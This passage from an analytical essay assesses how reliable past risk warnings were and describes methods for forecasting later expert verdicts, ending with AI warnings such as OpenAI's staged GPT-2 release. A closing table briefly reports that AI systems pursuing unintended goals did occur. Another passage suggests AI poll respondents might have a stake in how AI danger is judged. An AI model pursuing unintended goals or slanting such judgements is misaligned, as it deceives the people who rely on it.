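Thirty-one cases are too few to give precise odds. Even if they were a random sample, the real share of true warnings could be from about 40 to 75 per cent. The finding about sources is also partly circular. Mazur relied on established scientific institutions to judge which warnings were true, so warnings from those institutions may have had an advantage. The verdicts came 30 years later, mostly from different scientists with better data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

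Mazur's two signs would also have misled people about the most influential warning on the list, Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962). DDT did serious harm to wildlife, but a reader who relied on the signs would have had two reasons to doubt her. Carson was a writer with some scientific training and did not work at a research institution. Her readers had also recently heard about thalidomide, which did cause birth defects, and about a weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur counts as a false alarm.

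### Precautions that critics called needless

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is a direct search for false alarms, which the European Environment Agency's 2013 report updated. The researchers looked for cases that somebody had already called an overreaction and found 88, mostly in a few books, several of which were by opponents of regulation. Only four met their test, which required that officials had acted against a risk later shown, with high confidence, to be absent.

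| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and cancer of the pancreas |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where they ignored waste and cost |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

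The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that it does this by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. Food irradiation kills germs and insects with radiation. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no further uses until the 1980s, by which time international reviews had found such food safe to eat. Southern corn leaf blight, the maize fungus that Mazur had left out, ruined much of the 1970 harvest, so the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize for 1971. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

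The fourth case is the 1976 swine flu. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, because the outbreak at Fort Dix fitted three theories that experts then held: big epidemics come every eleven years, dangerous strains return after sixty or seventy years, and a new strain always causes an epidemic. There was some evidence against vaccinating. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, all mildly.

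We can estimate how likely a pandemic had to be for the programme to be worth its cost. Governments spent about $124 million on it, and lawsuits over side effects cost roughly another $100 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, including the economic cost of the deaths. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worthwhile at any probability above

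$224 million ÷ (0.5 × $3,900 million) ≈ 11 per cent.

For a pandemic like the one in 1957, which cost $7 billion, the threshold would be about 6 per cent. Adjusting for inflation would lower both thresholds. An official who put the chance at 20 per cent could therefore reasonably have supported vaccination. Stockpiling the vaccine might have been better still. One of the government's advisers proposed it, but others rejected the idea during a break in the meeting because they thought distribution would take too long.

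### How much depends on the definitions

Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, and Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that fear of false positives is "misplaced". The figure depends heavily on their definitions. They count a case as a real risk if the hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it, however small the harm. Acid rain qualified because it damaged some high mountain forests, but that doesn't show that the original fears were proportionate. Cox's complaint that the review calls uncertain risks real also has some merit, since the 28 real risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe.

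The largest category is undecided cases, some of which have since become clearer. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, most reviews of mobile phones had found no harm from less than ten years of use, but a few small studies had found slightly more brain tumours in people who had used them for longer. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of people for the World Health Organization and concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten or more years of use. A 2025 review of animal experiments found good evidence that radio waves can cause two kinds of tumour in male rats but, as the saccharin case showed, what happens in rats may not happen in people.

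The warning that phones cause brain cancer now looks like a false alarm, but it might not become the fifth case on Hansen and Tickner's list, because most authorities gave advice about phones without restricting them.

Hansen and Tickner usually refused to call a warning false when scientific panels disagreed. Mazur didn't let dissent alone stop him, so he reached firmer verdicts on some of the same dangers. For example, he dismisses the fears that silicone breast implants cause degenerative disease and that power lines cause leukaemia, and he counts the cranberry warning as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner list breast implants, electromagnetic fields and the cranberries as undecided.

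Hansen and Tickner published their verdict on every case, so anyone can recount them.

| Way of counting | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 cases, by their definition | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only real risks and false positives | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| The same, plus unregulated alarms counted as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus undecided cases counted as false | 47 of 75 | 63% |

The figures in the last two rows are too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, and some of the undecided risks will probably turn out to be real. But 5 per cent is too low if "false alarm" has its ordinary meaning.

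These percentages cover only warnings that a critic had called an overreaction, so they are not base rates for warnings in general. The review is better evidence of how often the critics were wrong, since Hansen and Tickner counted nearly a third of the cases as real dangers, including ozone loss, asbestos in schools and the effect of secondhand smoke on the lungs.

### Lists that could come out only one way

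In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), an account of their work, the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 forecasts had been wrong. Many forecasts had given a date without admitting any uncertainty.

Forecasts of the end of the world "are observed only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck put it, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. A record of 48 failures out of 48 is therefore less damning than it sounds. But many people would survive a famine or the flooding of a coastal city, so the failure of a forecast like that is evidence against whoever made it.

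The 48 expired forecasts are also unrepresentative of the full 79, because forecasts with short deadlines expire first, and predicting a catastrophe within ten years is a bolder claim than predicting one within a hundred. Their failure is therefore a good reason to distrust people who predict disaster by a near date, but a much weaker reason to distrust the 31 forecasts that were still open.

Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters, and that forecasts which mentioned it got less attention online. The failed forecasts people remember best may therefore come mostly from non-scientists. Mazur found no link between a warning's publicity and whether it was true, but the two findings are compatible because he compared only health scares that had made major news.

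*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, has the opposite bias. Its main cases are seven disasters that an expert had predicted and people in charge had failed to prevent, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Clarke and Eddy call these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. To recognise others, they propose a "Cassandra Coefficient", which rates the warning, the person giving it, the people who must act and the critics.

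The list of seven includes only warnings that came true, and failed warnings get much less attention, so it is hard to tell which features of the seven matter. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 10 are true. All 10 true warnings rest on careful data, but so do 60 of the 90 false ones. Someone who studied only the true warnings would conclude that careful data is a reliable sign of a true warning. But a warning based on careful data has a 1 in 7 chance of being true, hardly better than the 1 in 10 chance for warnings in general.

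*Book review*, a critique of *Warnings* by a professional investor, makes the same objection from experience. One of the book's heroes correctly warned about Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis, but the reviewer says that thousands of equally competent people try to warn about companies. He ignores most of them because the good warnings look too much like the bad ones. He also tried the coefficient on the Madoff case and found that it would have led him to give those warnings fairly low priority. Only one reader scored this one case, but the method should work on examples that its inventors chose.

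The review also picks out a more useful comparison from the book. Many people had warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too weak, and at one nuclear site somebody heeded the warnings and the plant was properly protected. Comparing that plant with Fukushima could show why one warning succeeded and another failed, which a list of failures alone can't do.

### What the rule for entry does to the count

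Weather forecasting has a much more complete record, because forecasters issue official tornado warnings before anyone knows whether a tornado will come. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

| Which warnings count | Number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Health dangers that made major news, 1948–1971 | 31 | 42% |
| Alarms that critics had called an overreaction | 88 | 5% |
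| Forecasts of climate catastrophe whose date has passed | 48 | 100% |
| Disasters that an expert had predicted in vain | 7 | 0% |
| Official tornado warnings in the United States | All | About 75% |

The rules for including cases make the 100 per cent and 0 per cent figures almost inevitable. The 5 per cent figure depends more on how a false alarm is defined. The 42 per cent figure is the most informative of the four, because a danger could be included in Lawless's book whether or not it was real. But it covers only American health scares that became big news.

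Forecasters can be right to issue tornado warnings even when most are false alarms, because sheltering for half an hour is a small disruption. The same rate of false alarms would be intolerable if every warning meant evacuating a city for a month.

Even with a fixed list, the share of warnings judged justified depends on who judges them. Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay’s Flaws*, looked at more than 500 substances that an American government programme had tested on animals, of which 259 produced some evidence of cancer. The programme itself later classed 89 of these (34 per cent) as known or probable human carcinogens. The US Environmental Protection Agency classed 40 (15 per cent) as carcinogens, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer 16 (6 per cent). The other positive animal tests were not all false alarms, because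 an agency may not have examined a substance or may lack enough evidence about people.

### The compilers' sympathies

Most people who compile these lists think society worries either too much or too little. Manuppello and Willett worked for an animal-rights group that opposes animal tests. Clarke had been a counter-terrorism adviser, and his warnings about al-Qaeda were ignored before the attacks of September 2001, so he had a personal reason to sympathise with other ignored experts.

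Hansen and Tickner wrote for a report that was mostly about missed warnings. Before publishing an earlier volume, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but its editors judged none suitable. A commentary published by Cambridge Network, a British business association, calls the agency "an organisation with a mission" and objects that Hansen and Tickner decided for themselves whether the evidence in each case justified high confidence.

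But the 88 cases came largely from writers who thought there was too much regulation, and Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately spread doubt about real dangers. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their sympathies probably affected the borderline cases, and a critic doing the same work might have found ten or fifteen false alarms instead of four. A fair critic would be much less likely to count asbestos or smoking as false alarms.

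Cancer researchers have had a similar argument about their own field. Boffetta and colleagues argued in 2008 that epidemiology is especially prone to false positives and that researchers tend to hype new findings. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replies that they gave few examples and ignored the dangers that epidemiological studies miss. Neither side can settle the argument by adding examples, because there are many examples of both kinds of mistake.

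### What a fairer list would need

A fairer list would start from records made before anyone knew the outcomes. A researcher could take every warning of serious harm in a set of scientific journals, newspapers and government reports from, say, 1975, and sample them at random. Researchers comparing how strictly the United States and Europe regulate did something close to this when they gathered almost 3,000 risks from three decades of publications and picked 100 at random. A random sample would include the dull, forgotten warnings, which may be most of them.

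It would also include warnings that were true but got little attention. A reviewer of Mazur's book in the journal *Choice* pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of such warnings. *Warnings* has since described several, but it gives no way to find the rest. Leaving out these neglected warnings makes warnings in general look less reliable than they are, while leaving out forgotten false alarms has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which group is larger.

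The people who judge the sample should not be those who chose it, and ideally they shouldn't know who gave each warning. Otherwise they may trust a famous laboratory more than a citizens' group, and so find that laboratories are more often right. They should judge the mechanism, size and timing of the harm separately, and say whether the warning was reasonable when made as well as whether it came true. The judges should include people who expect many false alarms and people who expect few. Where they disagree, the researcher should publish both counts.

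## Methods for forecasting what later experts will conclude

A random sample of old warnings would show how often experts later agree with them. Forecasting the verdict on a recent warning is harder, because the experts who give it will know about events that haven't happened yet. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. He argued that even this chronicler could not tell which events later historians will find significant. Nobody in 1618 could have described that year's revolt in Prague as the start of the Thirty Years War. A chronicler in July 1789 could not have seen the full importance of the storming of the Bastille without foreseeing the French Revolution and its effect on later ideas about who has the right to rule.

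The argument rules out certainty about what later experts will conclude, but not good guesses. For example, people called the moon landing historic at the time, and historians still agree. Researchers can measure how often such guesses are right.

### Two million cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested Danto's claim on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats sent and received between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of US foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers scored it using 22 of its labels, such as how secret it was and whether it needed the president's attention.

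In a sample with equal numbers of historic cables (those chosen for the official record) and others, the correlation between a cable's score and its chance of selection was 0.89. Across all the cables, it fell to 0.45, and the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be in the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. The diplomats' judgement was the same in both tests, but historic cables were much rarer in the second. If 80 per cent of historic cables and 5 per cent of the others carried an "urgent" label, 94 per cent of the urgent cables in an evenly mixed sample would be historic. With 1,132 other cables for every historic one, as in the full collection, only 1.4 per cent would be.

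The researchers also trained a computer model on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and had it predict their choices for 1979. The model used the cables' text as well as their labels. The historians had chosen 168 cables from 1979, or about one in 1,900.

| Method | Cables picked | Correct picks | Historic cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 (2%) | 151 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 (14%) | 141 |

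The model did better than these figures suggest, because 83 of its 173 wrong picks were about the same subjects as its correct ones, and the historians didn't need to print every cable about a negotiation. But it also learned from choices that historians made decades later, which nobody could have done in 1979. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) quotes the sociologist Emily Erikson cautioning that those choices were the subjective judgement of a few historians.

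The cables the model missed fit Danto's argument better than the ones it wrongly picked. It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people. The diplomats had filed the cable as routine administration, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights. The historians chose no other cable like it from those years, so the model had no example to learn from.

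An event's importance is a separate question from whether a warning about it was justified. Historians are still interested in the swine flu affair of 1976, although the pandemic never came. Forecasting how experts will judge a famous warning also doesn't require finding it among thousands of forgotten ones. Mazur judged 18 of the 31 health warnings he studied to be true, a proportion much closer to that of the evenly mixed set than to that of the full set of cables.

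Danto's argument applies most to the parts of a verdict that nobody can yet know, such as whether a predicted harm will occur and whether the response will prove worthwhile. But whether a warning was reasonable when made depends on evidence that already exists, so an ideal chronicler could judge that today. Later experts might still disagree if their standards of evidence had changed.

### Forecasting what the archives will show

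In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians should forecast what undiscovered or unopened records will show, and call such forecasts retrodictions. Historians already make them without saying so. One concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Records from both countries later showed that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain has still not paid them.

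A historian could end an article with a few predictions and a level of confidence in each, or publish predictions before visiting an archive. Gill and colleagues also propose tournaments. The organisers would collect recently released documents that the participants haven't seen and describe the background to each one. Participants would predict what each document says and give their reasons and confidence, and the organisers would score the predictions. Under the Brier rule, someone who gave an 80 per cent chance that a memo recommended an air strike would score 0.04 if it did and 0.64 if it didn't.

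The answers would be available at once, and the participants would have no hindsight about the documents. With enough questions, the organisers could learn whether specialists predict the documents' contents better than generalists, and whether Tetlock's foxes, who draw on many ideas, do better than his hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. A tournament could also test rival accounts of a close call. If Russia released the Soviet air force's records from East Germany for November 1983, organisers could ask whether they contain an order to load nuclear weapons during NATO's Able Archer exercise. Historians who think the Soviet alert was dangerous should give such an order a higher probability than those who think it was routine.

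Records can't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Even a complete Soviet archive would not show how commanders would have reacted if the Americans had raised their own alert, and much of the disagreement about 1983 depends on that. Some records no longer exist, and some decisions were never written down. Governments may also release harmless files first, so skill at predicting what those contain might not carry over to files that are still secret. If the organisers picked documents because they were surprising, even careful historians would look overconfident.

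The 2025 article is a proposal and gives no tournament results. Penn State's *Predicting the Past* describes the pilot project's plan to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and government debt. Three hundred yes-or-no predictions would measure the group's success rate to within about 6 percentage points, but a hundred on one subject would measure it only to within about 10.

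### Paying forecasters to predict each other

For some questions no document will ever contain the answer, and for others it will come too late to reward anyone. Reciprocal scoring tries to give people a reason to think hard about such questions anyway. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how an organiser splits good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person for being close to the median forecast of the other team. The penalty is

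(*f* − *m*)²,

where *f* is the person's forecast and *m* is the other team's median. Suppose the question is whether experts in 2050 will call a certain warning justified, and the other team's median is 30 per cent. Someone who said 35 per cent loses 0.0025 points, and someone who said 60 per cent loses 0.09.

The rule rewards agreement, so the organiser needs a reason to expect people to agree on the truth rather than on something easier. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They would win if they all said zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too.

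People may also leave out something they know if they think the other team doesn't know it. Large teams make this less likely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 per cent.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method with 1,284 participants, who forecast the answers to ten questions about subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The answers were known by the end of the month. One group competed for prizes by trying to be accurate, another by trying to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a third was entered in a lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the group predicting the superforecasters and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's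 whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the group predicting the superforecasters.

This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict an expert panel as to predict the truth. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself, because the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, and nobody can yet award such prizes for predicting a verdict in 2100. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a trusted substitute for the truth.

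Karger and colleagues tried the full method in August 2020, when two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Afterwards, 7 of the 19 survey respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, but described the difference as small.

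### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks people two questions. They give their own answer, and they estimate what share of the others will give each answer. People earn points for accurate estimates, and their own answer earns

log(actual share ÷ average predicted share).

Suppose 40 per cent of a panel call a warning overblown, but its members had predicted, on average, that 25 per cent would. Each person who gave that answer scores the natural logarithm of 40 ÷ 25, or about 0.47 points. The 60 per cent who called the warning justified each lose about 0.22 points, because the average prediction for that answer was 75 per cent.

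Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same comparison to choose the best answer. Here their method would choose "overblown", even though most of the panel disagreed. They illustrate the reasoning by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than the group predicts.

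Across 490 questions, this rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48 per cent on questions about state capitals but by only 14 per cent on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to value paintings. For a painting worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The rule partly corrected this by requiring only about a quarter of the votes to choose the higher valuation.

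*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* provides separate evidence that the scoring makes people more honest. In its tests, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, but a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the made-up ones, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

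All of these tests used questions with established answers that at least some participants could have known. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can give the wrong answer when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking what is likely "given current evidence", which suits the question of whether a warning was reasonable when made.

The rule can also favour cranks instead of an informed minority. Suppose 5 per cent of a panel hold an absurd theory and guess that 30 per cent agree with them, while everyone else guesses 2 per cent. The average guess is 3.4 per cent, so the theory is more popular than expected and the rule selects it. An organiser should therefore examine the minority's evidence before accepting a minority answer that the rule selects.

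### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders when an event happens or fails to happen. A self-resolving market pays them according to a later forecast in the same market. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version in which people make forecasts one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones. After every forecast there is a small chance that the market stops. The last few people get a fixed fee. Everyone else gets

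*r* log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability before their turn, *q* is their own forecast and *r* is the final forecast. Suppose a trader moves the probability from 20 to 30 per cent. If the market ends at 40 per cent, the trader earns about 0.08 points, and if it ends back at 20 per cent, the trader loses about 0.03. Someone who just repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so people can't all profit by agreeing on an arbitrary number.

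To discourage traders from misleading the person who makes the final forecast, the market has to be long enough for later traders to bring plenty of new information. In the mathematical model, an early trader's possible influence on the final forecast shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each later forecast. If that proportion is 10 per cent, 22 later forecasts reduce the upper limit on this influence by about 90 per cent. The organiser can run the market without knowing the truth, but needs traders who start from the same assumptions, reason correctly and have independent evidence, which specialists who have read the same papers don't have.

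Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under these conditions, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They say the most important remaining task is to test the design on real people. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* compared simpler self-resolving markets with ordinary ones, and the results support the idea that traders tend to bet on what they think is true.

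A determined manipulator might disrupt that habit. If someone with a political motive drives down the price in an ordinary market, others can profit by buying, because the outcome of the event will eventually determine the payout. In a self-resolving market, they profit only if later traders also resist the manipulation.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

One objection to all three methods is that they reward people for guessing an error that everyone shares. Suppose the experts in a field are all about 10 percentage points too optimistic because they rely on the same flawed review, and each also has individual errors of about 20 points. If an organiser divides 200 of them into two teams, the individual errors mostly cancel out. The two averages will typically differ by only about 3 points, which would look like evidence of accuracy even though both are about 10 points too optimistic.

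The Covid-19 tournament may have had this problem, because its scoring gave neither team a reason to correct an error that the other team shared. The forecasters' combined median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 forecast was not absurd, since the forecasters had given a total that high about a 25 per cent chance.

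This is less of a problem if the aim is to forecast a verdict rather than the truth. If later experts will still believe the flawed review, a forecast of their verdict should reflect its error. It should also allow for hindsight bias, which those experts will probably have. Forecasting is harder when someone will discover the error in, say, 2060, because forecasters who make the same error now cannot predict its discovery.

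Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want to use these methods alongside ordinary accuracy scores. That seems sensible, because questions with early answers show who forecasts well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who were good at predicting their colleagues' views gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But this skill isn't enough on its own to identify good forecasters, because people with typical opinions can predict others well just by assuming that everyone thinks as they do.

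### A market on the verdict of 2100

On Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, the market *If humanity survives to 2100* is a direct forecast of a future expert verdict. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing human extinction, or "a fate worse than extinction", before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38 per cent. If the market pays out at the figure the experts give, 38 per cent is roughly the average figure traders expect, not the chance that experts will find the warnings justified. The average would be the same whether all traders expected 38 per cent or half expected 0 and half expected 76.

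The experts polled are to include philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and "superintelligences". The market's creator doesn't say how to weight them, and a million copies of one AI system could outvote every human. AI systems might also have an interest in how people judge the danger from AI. The creator would have to live until 2100 to run the poll. When a trader asked what would happen if the creator died before then, the creator replied that whoever was in charge should try to do what the creator would have done.

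A different problem is that the poll can take place only if AI hasn't killed everyone. Traders can ignore the possibility of extinction because nobody would be left to collect any winnings, and nearly all the experts who answer will know that the catastrophe didn't happen. One trader commented that "the hindsight bias will be enormous". If the bias were as strong as in Fischhoff's experiments, experts who would have said 38 per cent without hindsight would say about 23 per cent. A price of 38 per cent could therefore mean that traders think the right figure was 38 per cent and aren't allowing for this bias, or that they think it was about 55 per cent and are allowing for it.

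Another trader replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without enormous hindsight bias. Tetlock and Lebow's experiments give some reason to doubt that, because experts' estimates for the crisis changed with the wording of the question.

The long delay makes the price even less informative. Suppose a trader in 2025 was certain that the experts would say 10 per cent. Betting against the market would cost 62 units of play money and return 90 in 2100, a gain of only 0.5 per cent a year. The trader could do far better on a market that closes next month, so the price can stay wrong for decades. Apparently only 17 people had traded in this market by September 2025.

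### A better question

Careful wording can't prevent every problem. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes 1,499 computer-written questions. When a professional forecaster checked 100 of them, 3 turned out to have no fair answer, and the automatic system had noticed only one of those. A question that stays open for decades has many more ways to go wrong. Still, most of the faults in the Manifold market are avoidable. A better version might read:

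> On 1 March 2037 the organiser will choose 200 people at random under rules it published in 2027: 50 AI researchers, 50 specialists in other large risks, 50 historians of science and 50 forecasters with good records. All of them will read the same file of pre-2024 documents, which the organiser sealed in 2027, and then answer this question: "Going only by what people could have known at the end of 2023, what probability should a careful person have given to AI causing human extinction before 2075?" The market will pay out at the median answer. If fewer than 100 people reply, or if nobody can run the poll, traders will get their money back.

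This version defines the experts in advance, drops the vague phrase "fate worse than extinction", and specifies that the panel should judge the evidence available in 2023, not the outcome. To check the effect of wording, the organiser could ask half the panel for the probability that AI would not cause extinction. People who warn about AI and people who doubt the danger should choose the documents together, because documents chosen by only one group could decide the result.

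The trader who was sure of 10 per cent would now earn about 3.8 per cent a year, which is still modest but much better than 0.5 per cent. The organiser could also pay interest on the stakes.

With the shorter wait, the panel of 2037 won't know what happens by 2075, so its verdict will be provisional. The organiser could repeat the poll every ten years with the same file and question to measure directly how verdicts change over time. Any large shift in the answers would have to come from later events, new standards of evidence, a different mix of people or chance. But the members of each panel would still read the old documents knowing what had happened since.

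### Judges who have read nothing later

A language model trained only on text from before a certain date has no information about later events, so in principle it could judge an old warning without hindsight. Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events is easier, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries to improve this approach with prompts based on recall. But a model trained on later text may still use what it learned from it, just as Fischhoff's students couldn't disregard the outcomes they had read.

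Researchers have therefore begun to build models from old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has a training cut-off of 1913, and tests it and similar models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures surprise, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the text describing an event. Surprise began to rise around each model's cut-off and was higher for later events, as expected if the models had seen little or no text from after their cut-offs.

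That doesn't rule out leakage, because a few misdated pages could reveal how a famous warning turned out without changing the model's average surprise. The researchers therefore also asked the models questions about the events. A wrong answer about 1969 is evidence against leakage only if the model can answer similar questions about 1869, because a weak model may fail at both. The researchers used a modern AI model to choose the events and mark the answers, which favours events covered in modern models' training data.

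Leakage can start with misdated books. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, was trained on books that another language model had sorted by date, and any book dated too early could bring in later knowledge. A new edition of an old book may also have a modern preface. Researchers could test for leakage by asking the model about things that no evidence of the time could have settled, such as the year of the next influenza pandemic. A model that repeatedly did better than chance would probably have seen later text.

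Even without leakage, a model's assessments would be imperfect, because it learns the opinions of its time along with the evidence. In 1925 several American health scientists warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. The next year a government committee found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. A model trained on text up to 1930 might repeat the committee's view, which would show what a well-read person of 1930 was likely to think but not whether the committee had weighed the evidence well. The model would be most useful alongside a panel of modern experts reading the same documents, since a large disagreement would be a reason to look for hindsight in the panel or period bias in the model.

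None of these models covers the period of most warnings in living memory. A model with a 1913 cut-off can't be used to judge the swine flu decision of 1976, and training one with a 1976 cut-off would require a great deal of text that is still in copyright. The AI warnings of 2023 are easier to handle because several companies published complete models that year. A library could store these with the sealed documents, and a panel in 2050 could then question a model whose training data contained nothing about the years in between. Those models are much weaker than current ones, and their makers trained them in how to talk about the dangers of AI, so the panel should be especially careful with their answers on that subject.

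## AI warnings that can already be judged

A panel in 2050 might need sealed documents and old language models to judge the AI warnings of 2023 fairly. Some other AI warnings are easier to judge, because much of what they predicted should have happened by now if they were right. The following verdicts seem fair on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Warning | Did it come true? | Was it reasonable when made? | Was the response worth its cost? |
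|---|---|---|---|
| People would misuse GPT-2 (2019) | Hardly at all | Yes, with the doubts OpenAI stated | Probably, because it cost little |
| AI fakes would sway elections (2024) | Not on any scale that researchers could detect | Yes as a concern, but the boldest claims went too far | Yes for some measures |
| AI would pursue unintended goals (2014–2016) | Misbehaviour yes, catastrophe no | Yes | Yes for better training, undecided for the rest |
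| AI would make cyberattacks easier (2018) | The ability came, with limited known harm | Yes | Probably |
| AI would improve quickly (2022) | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse it, such as writing misleading news, impersonating others, and mass-producing abusive posts or spam. The company published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could copy the work.

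People now tend to remember OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as stronger than it was. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but the GPT-2 announcement doesn't contain it. Researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make, while critics called it a publicity stunt.

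OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes what the company had learned by then. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so the final increase in size made the writing only slightly more credible. Another group trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions, which showed that misuse was possible. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

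That finding was weak evidence of safety, because machine-written text is hard to recognise. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's writing. But if it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 1 per cent of the posts on a website, people would have written about 84 per cent of the posts it flagged.

Better evidence came after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2 model. As with recombinant DNA, lifting the restriction made it possible to check whether it had been preventing harm. No known wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, so withholding the model probably prevented very little.

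Some of the feared misuse came later, with better models. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Impersonation became a serious crime more through video than through text. In January 2024, fraudsters obtained $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by using AI-generated participants in a video conference, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

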